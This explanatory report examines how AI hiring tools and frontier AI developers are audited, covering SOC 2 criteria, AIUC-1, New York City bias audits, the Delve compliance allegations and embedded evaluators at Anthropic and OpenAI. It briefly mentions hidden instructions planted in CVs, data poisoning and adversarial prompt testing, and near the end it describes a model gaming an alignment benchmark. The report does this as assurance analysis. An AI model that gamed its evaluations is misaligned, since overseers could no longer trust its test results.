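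Suppose the vendor adds processing integrity next year and promises customers that every release will pass T-14, the test of age bias, before going live. It can then list T-14 as a control. The accountant would check that each release has a report that predates its launch and shows a result below the limit of 1 point. This would be useful evidence that the vendor keeps its promise, but the accountant might accept the limit and the 400 pairs of CVs without questioning them.

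The carve-out leaves a larger gap for training data. The accountant can confirm that the vendor asked its supplier whether the data included CVs and recorded the partial answer, but nobody in the examination can find out what the data contained.

Sensiba also sells agreed-upon procedures engagements for these questions. The employer and the vendor could agree that an accountant will draw 200 new pairs of CVs from a set the vendor has never seen, send them to release 2.5 and report the average gap. The result would be more informative about age bias than a SOC 2 report on security, although the companies might agree on an easy test.

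### The proposed criteria of October 2026

In October 2026, the AICPA proposed new Trust Services Criteria that explicitly address AI. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements in areas that need more attention. KPMG expects the new criteria to apply specifically to SOC 2 and SOC 3.

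The AI topics appear as points of focus. These are characteristics listed under a criterion that help a company and its accountant decide whether the controls meet it. The vendor already has records for most of the topics that Umesh lists:

| Proposed topic | What the vendor could show |
|---|---|
| AI governance | The AI policy, and Ines Moreau's signed decisions to accept risks |
| Model monitoring | The daily check of 50 invented CVs |
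| Prompt manipulation | The test with 300 CVs that contained hidden instructions |
| Data poisoning | Proof that the service doesn't learn from applicants' CVs |
| Disclosure of AI-generated outputs | Instructions telling recruiters that a language model writes the scores and reasons |
| Management of training data | The record of where the test CVs came from, and the supplier's partial answer about its data |
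| Risks from automated decisions | The risk register and the rule that a recruiter confirms every rejection |

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. An applicant can't poison the CV ranker by uploading a CV, because the vendor doesn't train on applicants' CVs. Someone could still have poisoned Corvid 3's original training data, and the vendor has no way to check this.

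Umesh's list doesn't mention bias or accuracy by name. Its point on automated decisions could lead an accountant to ask about age bias, but a company with only a security report might argue that unfair rankings fall outside the report's scope. The new criteria would probably help more with attacks on AI systems than with poor decisions by systems that haven't been attacked.

#### Why points of focus don't bind

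Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus. The company and its accountant decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. The vendor could still receive a clean opinion if it skipped the point on data poisoning and explained that it trains no model.

Advisers sometimes describe the points of focus as stricter than they are. Wolf & Company writes that the 2022 revision introduced "new control requirements", but the AICPA did not change the criteria themselves that year. EY is more careful in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), which says companies "may need" to change their controls and disclosures.

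A point of focus is optional, but it can still strongly affect an examination. Once "prompt manipulation" appears under a criterion, an accountant who examines a language-model product without asking about it will have trouble defending the work. The vendor would at least have to explain why hidden instructions in a CV can't change its score. But two accountants could disagree about whether 300 test CVs are enough, because a point of focus doesn't set a pass mark.

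#### When the new criteria would apply

Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

The vendor's first report will therefore use the current criteria. Its next report could also use them if the examination covers the year from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028. Customers might then wait until spring 2029 for a report under the new criteria. An employer that doesn't want to wait can ask the vendor to adopt the new criteria early, or to add controls on the AI topics to its 2028 report.

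#### The proposal on system descriptions

In November 2026, the AICPA proposed updating its separate criteria for describing a system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The current criteria require management to describe the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind the service, and to disclose significant changes during the period a Type 2 report covers. The vendor could comply with a sentence such as "the service uses a third-party language model". A more useful description would give the June snapshot of Corvid 3, the prompt and filter versions, and the date each one changed. The vendor can copy these details from its identity record without waiting for new criteria.

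### Adding ISO/IEC 42001 controls to SOC 2

A company can ask its accountant to examine other criteria along with the Trust Services Criteria, and the result is known as SOC 2+. If the company adds controls from ISO/IEC 42001, the accountant can test the same impact assessment and supplier records that the certification auditor read.

The vendor remains responsible for testing the AI and runs its test battery for every release. The accountant checks the test records when preparing each report, usually once a year. The accounting firm charges more for the wider examination. An employer that already has the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets more detail from a SOC 2+ report, but no new test of age bias.

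A SOC 2+ report also can't replace an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If a customer's contract requires one, the vendor still has to pay a certification body for it. The vendor can save some time by collecting the evidence once for both.

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, runs a public register in which cloud and AI companies publish details of their security controls. Its AI programme, STAR for AI, uses the AI Controls Matrix. Coalfire's *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI* describes the programme as a supplement to SOC 2, and Coalfire counts 243 control objectives in the matrix, across 18 domains.

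At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about how its AI service implements the controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* makes clear that nobody outside the company audits the answers. The company can also submit the questionnaire to "Valid-AI-ted", an automated scoring service, and receive a badge. The software can find thin or missing answers, but it doesn't send any CVs to the ranker, so a vendor could earn the badge after falsely claiming to test every filter.

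Level 2 adds an outside audit. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it in November 2025, the level was for companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now lists four routes: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, and the two ISO standards together. Every route also requires a questionnaire that has passed the automated scoring.

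In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant tests the vendor's controls, while testing the AI is left to the vendor. The matrix gives the accountant many more AI controls to examine than SOC 2 alone, but T-14 would still be the vendor's own test, and the vendor would decide how often to run it.

Accounting and certification firms profit from the extra work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Code of Practice for Assessment Firms Offering STAR* (2025) gives them sales pitch templates and advice on how to "upsell STAR services". The service may be useful, but the vendor should ask which customers want it before answering questions on 243 objectives.

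### AIUC-1

Of these add-ons, only AIUC-1 includes tests of the AI by someone other than its vendor. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

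AIUC carries out the technical tests and issues the certificate. An accredited auditor separately collects evidence about the company's controls and writes a report. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, reports that an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that certification requires testing the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. The vendor's own test of hidden instructions used 300 CVs.

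AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, while the audit of controls is annual. Quarterly testing would have covered the new filter within about three months of its launch, even if the vendor had forgotten to test it. But Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A customer should ask for the latest quarterly results and check which model version, tools and data they cover.

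AIUC-1 would fit a later release of the CV ranker that emails applicants and books interviews. Release 2.4 is hardly an agent, but the standard doesn't define the term, so the vendor could certify it anyway. The vendor could also limit the scope to something like the interview calendar, leaving out the ranking that decides who gets an interview.

The tests may also be weaker on the questions that matter most to applicants. Zeltser warns that some safety and society controls depend on judgement and that a company may be able to meet them with documents alone. An employer should therefore look for the bias test itself, because thousands of attempts to trick an agent would not show whether it treats honest applicants equally.

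#### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the conflict to the one before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to securities whose issuers paid them.

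Companies pay for AIUC certification, as they do for SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, but AIUC also controls the criteria, the technical tests and the decision to certify. If too many customers failed, it could lose income from both certificates and insurance.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This argument is good for harms that lead to large claims, such as an agent leaking a customer database. It is less convincing for age bias in hiring, where a rejected applicant may never discover the cause or make a claim. The incentive also depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing on to other insurers.

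Other organisations involved with AIUC-1 also have a stake in it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) contributes to the standard and since June has let certified companies display its mark on the STAR register. KPMG had one of its own agents certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. Their involvement adds expertise, but not the separation between standard-setter, accreditor and certifier that ISO/IEC 42001 has.

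### The joint AICPA offering

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Coalfire had described a combination of SOC 2 and AI controls a year earlier, so the claim to be first depends heavily on the word "comprehensive". The Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027, after a pilot.

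The combination makes sense because a SOC 2 examination can show whether the vendor controlled its changes for six months but doesn't include attacks on the product. AIUC's tests can add evidence of how an agent responds to an attack on a given day, though they can't show who approved last month's prompt. If the joint offering keeps AIUC-1's present division of work, AIUC will test the AI every quarter and accountants will examine the controls.

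Accountants would gain a new service to sell. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises a report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart that had already presented AI assurance as an opportunity for the profession. The AICPA's involvement may give AIUC-1 more credibility, but AIUC's conflict of interest remains unless someone independent gains power over the tests or the certificates.

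| Add-on | Who tests the AI itself | How often | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 with ISO/IEC 42001 controls | The vendor; an accountant checks the records | As the vendor decides; accountant usually yearly | Accounting firm |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor, if anyone | As the vendor decides | The vendor, through a cheap sign of trust |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 with SOC 2 | The vendor; an accountant checks the controls | As the vendor decides; accountant usually yearly | Accounting firm |
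| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Every quarter; audit of controls yearly | AIUC, through certificates and insurance; audit firms |
| Joint AICPA and AIUC offering | AIUC, if the roles stay the same | Every quarter, if the schedule stays the same | AIUC and accounting firms |

For release 2.4, the vendor would probably do best to add processing integrity to its next SOC 2 examination and pay for an independent repeat of T-14 with new CVs. AIUC-1 becomes more attractive once the service can send emails and book interviews, because a hidden instruction in a CV could then make the service take one of those actions instead of just changing a score.

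## How well such files and audits have worked

Companies often publish no evidence when they can decide for themselves whether a law covers them. A customer with a single audit report can rarely tell careful work from copied text. The clearest cases so far are New York City's bias audits, a dispute over hundreds of SOC 2 reports, and the first assessments by outsiders working inside large AI companies.

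### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 (4.6 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3 percent) had posted the required notice to applicants. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites 19 published audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024 the number had grown to at least 116, which is still small for a city with many thousands of employers.

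These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer that publishes no audit may be ignoring the law, or it may not use a hiring tool. It may use one but believe it is exempt because its recruiters have the main say. Or it may have stopped using the tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers did so even though nobody was enforcing the law. Anyone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

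The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly consider themselves not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. If the employer that uses the CV ranker had an office in New York, it could rely on this and publish nothing. The city could check the employer's reasoning against the logs, which record how often recruiters departed from the ranking and how long they spent on each application. But the city would need a reason to ask for the logs, and it wouldn't get one from an employer that publishes nothing. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would close this loophole and let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers.

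The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. *Null Compliance* found that nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, and a ratio below that level is the traditional warning sign of discrimination. That could mean that most hiring tools are fair, or that employers with bad results decided the law didn't cover them. Suppose 100 employers each use a ranker, and 30 of the rankers have a ratio below 0.8. If those 30 employers publish nothing and 14 of the other 70 publish their audits, every published audit will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

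Even published audits can cover very different things. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether the auditor must examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or only part of it. They also let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor of the CV ranker could compare the scores of men and women, while another compared the rates at which recruiters rejected them. Both could follow the rules and still report different ratios for the same employer.

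### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

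In the most telling result, DiNapoli's state auditors rechecked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). These instances are only potential violations because the auditors still faced the question of which tools the law covers. But a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap, which suggests that at least some of the silence in the earlier study was unlawful.

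The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A regulator that relies on complaints will hear least about these employers, because applicants rarely complain about a tool they don't know about. It could instead ask vendors for lists of their New York customers, which would include employers that had disclosed nothing.

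The Comptroller also faulted the department for incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of the bias audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, makes software that prepares companies for SOC 2 examinations and similar audits. It promised to finish in days what usually takes months. In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one of its customers, working with people at other customers and publishing as DeepDelver, accused it of faking compliance. The accusation, published in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), relied partly on a spreadsheet of customers' audit reports that the company had left open to the public.

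IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the analysis of those reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical standard text with the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports, the kind that covers a period, had the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. The accusers also allege that someone wrote audit conclusions before the audit periods had ended, and that reports described controls as effective when evidence such as access reviews was missing.

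According to DeepDelver's article, the platform offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, ten standard risks for the risk assessment and three invented security incidents. A new customer could publish a "trust page" full of security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver's own page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, although the company had only run an automated scan.

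Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the evidence it allegedly pre-filled consisted of standard templates. It also says customers can choose their auditors, in response to the claim that it steered nearly all of them to a few audit firms.

The template defence explains only some of the evidence. Accountants use standard wording in their opinions, so 494 honest reports would share many sentences. But their results should differ, because examiners usually find that a control failed somewhere. Even if only one honest Type 2 report in 20 contained such an exception, the chance that 259 independent reports would contain none is 0.95^259, or about 1 in 600,000. Anyone with the leaked reports can therefore learn more by counting exceptions than by counting repeated sentences. The dates would be even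 better evidence, because a draft from January that already states how a control worked until the end of February can't rest on a test of February's records.

The accusers are anonymous and plainly hostile to Delve, and on 31 March 2026 IANS was still qualifying their allegations with "if accurate". Some of what DeepDelver reports also reflects badly on the customers. The author's company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them. It had also bargained the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, which was to include ISO/IEC 27001 certification and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even if the whole sum had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. A buyer who only needs a report to close a sale has little reason to question whether the work can be done for that price.

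The people who rely on the report bear the risk. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and check that the evidence behind them exists and is current. The employer in the example could ask the CV-ranking vendor for the access review of 1 January. A real review lists the accounts someone checked and, in this case, should lead to the engineer's account, which stayed open for a week after she left.

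### The accountants' response

The AICPA had worried about such reports before DeepDelver published anything. An article in its journal on 1 February 2026 warned that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of SOC examinations. In May the institute sent an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work, normally every three years.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the problem of SOC 2 engagements that have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An engagement that ignores the client's particular risks in this way is "nonconforming", meaning it materially breaches professional standards. According to the alert, one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal this, and reviewers should also ask which outside platform the firm used and whether the firm had enough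 time for the work. If something looks wrong, they may pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

Since 1 June, AICPA staff have aimed to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. An expert may also re-check a reviewer's conclusion. A firm with nonconforming engagements may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its finished work.

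Comparing reports is the right method, because a copied report can look reasonable by itself. Delve's customers noticed so little until the leak because each had only one report. But a sample of five is much more likely to expose a firm that copies every report than one that copies only when it is busy. If a firm copied one report in five, a random sample of five would include at least two copies only about 26 percent of the time, although last year's reports give the reviewer another chance to spot them. The Journal of Accountancy gives no figure for how many engagements are nonconforming, so the problem could be confined to a few high-volume firms or be fairly common.

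Peer review also applies only to accountants. A software company that supplies false minutes to its customers has no peer reviewer.

### What different kinds of access reveal

Even an honest auditor can miss a serious problem with too little access to the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, which lets them calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model slightly to check for abilities that don't appear in its ordinary answers. The third kind, "outside-the-box" access, covers documents, training data, code and internal test results, which the paper argues help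 auditors decide where to look.

The mistakes in the CV-ranking example show why no single kind of access is enough:

| Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | No test report for filters version 7 | Applicants who never got a score |
| Queries to the service | Lower scores for older applicants in new pairs of CVs | The vendor's broken promise to test every change |
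| Logs and the employer's database | The eight applicants without a score, and rejections that no recruiter confirmed | Why the software or the recruiters behaved that way |
| Conversations with staff | Engineers who type version numbers into the log by hand | Whatever the staff don't know or won't admit |
| Weights of the language model | Signs that the model works out age from job dates | How recruiters use the score |

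Giving auditors deeper access costs more and increases the risk of a leak. For the CV ranker, an auditor would probably learn more from the logs and two conversations than from the weights, which the supplier would refuse to share.

Access to staff and internal records matters more when a company uses a powerful model before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as a monitoring system that doesn't cover every use of the model. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from wider access, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

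The public and private versions of a report by Anthropic allow an unusually direct comparison. In the public version, from August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, also read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

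Both versions give a likely factor below 2, but only the private one shows how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A proposal for graded assurance

An audit can involve an afternoon of reading documents or months of work inside a company. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers could tell how much checking supported a claim. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At AAL-4, the highest, auditors continuously verify a company's claims with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. They recommend AAL-1 as a general starting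 point for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

Accountants already make a similar but simpler distinction between reviews and examinations. The AI levels would also show how much the auditors could see and how far they had to trust the company. This would help a customer compare two reports that are both labeled "independently assessed".

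An assurance level, however, describes how thoroughly a system was checked, not what the audit found. A dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit, and a company might advertise the level without mentioning the findings. Any scheme of this kind also needs someone to decide whether an auditor worked at the stated level, or low-priced auditors could grant AAL-2 without doing the work it requires.

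### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two of the largest AI companies let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. It reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

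OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

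| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Internal data and documents, and about 15 interviews | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; the models' raw reasoning; selected tests and safety documents | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
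| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Further limits | None that METR describes as a veto | No published results about internal-only models | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
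| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic removed evidence, and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How removed evidence and refused confirmations affected the conclusions |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the length of METR's first assessment and the number of interviews. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe Apollo's terms. METR and Transluce accept no payment for this work, though the companies cover the computing costs.

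Apollo's rule about conversations has some basis in ordinary auditing, where an employee's statement is never sufficient evidence by itself. Staff can be wrong, and a formal confirmation makes the company answerable for the fact. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, the records don't show it, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined. The ban on results about internal-only models is a more serious limit on Transluce, since outsiders can't test unreleased models in any other way. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, will receive Transluce's complete report.

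Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI has accepted credible evaluators without being forced to. He thinks the pilot plausibly meets the pledge on outside evaluation that companies made in a White House accord, but does not meet Altman's own promise.

#### How much Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's more generous terms did not produce a report that outsiders could check. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative.

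METR still published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The supporting benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing had changed, while 2.9 would be alarming. Readers without the redacted evidence have to trust METR's judgement about where in that range the true figure lies.

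A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material in November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy, especially as it has called for slower AI development, but it could use the same reason to withhold almost any embarrassing detail about its research.

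The redactions did less damage because METR was free to mention them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The CV-ranking vendor's list of questions its model supplier refused to answer serves the same purpose.

### Do files reward paperwork over safety?

Critics of audits argue that organisations learn to produce whatever the auditor counts. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this case in *The Audit Society* (1997), describing many audits as rituals that comfort people but tell them little. A company with limited time may write 60 risk entries instead of fixing the worst of those risks. If DeepDelver's account is right, Delve's customers are an extreme example. The AICPA's concern about identical SOC 2 reports also supports the critics, as does the study of 97,940 AI bills of materials, which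 were often valid in form but contained no information about risks.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection for the most advanced models. It argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game that benchmark. An auditor can then confirm that the company ran its tests, but nobody can say whether passing them means the model is safe. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can debate it. The objection is weaker for a CV ranker, because an auditor can measure its age bias with 400 pairs of CVs.

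Supporters of files reply that without records nobody can trace a failure or punish anyone for it. New York City's experience is good evidence for them, because the department struggled most with employers that had disclosed nothing. Even the scandal over Delve partly supports them, because the accusers built their case by comparing 494 audit reports, which they could not have done if the assurances had only been spoken. METR could see how close Anthropic was to its threshold because the company had written down a more candid estimate than the one it published.

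The supporters' examples show that records help people discover problems afterwards, but not that keeping records prevents harm. Neither *Null Compliance* nor the Comptroller's audit measured whether applicants had a fairer chance of a job once employers published audits. Simply comparing employers that publish with those that don't wouldn't settle the question, because employers choose whether to publish, and those that do may have been fairer from the start.

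Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. The plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants began to pollute less.

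Both groups had much the same paperwork, so the experiment suggests that who picks and pays the auditor matters more than how much a company has to document. Vendors and employers currently choose and pay the auditors for most SOC 2 examinations, ISO/IEC 42001 audits and New York bias audits. A city could run the same experiment on hiring tools by assigning bias auditors to a random half of its employers and comparing whom the two groups interview.
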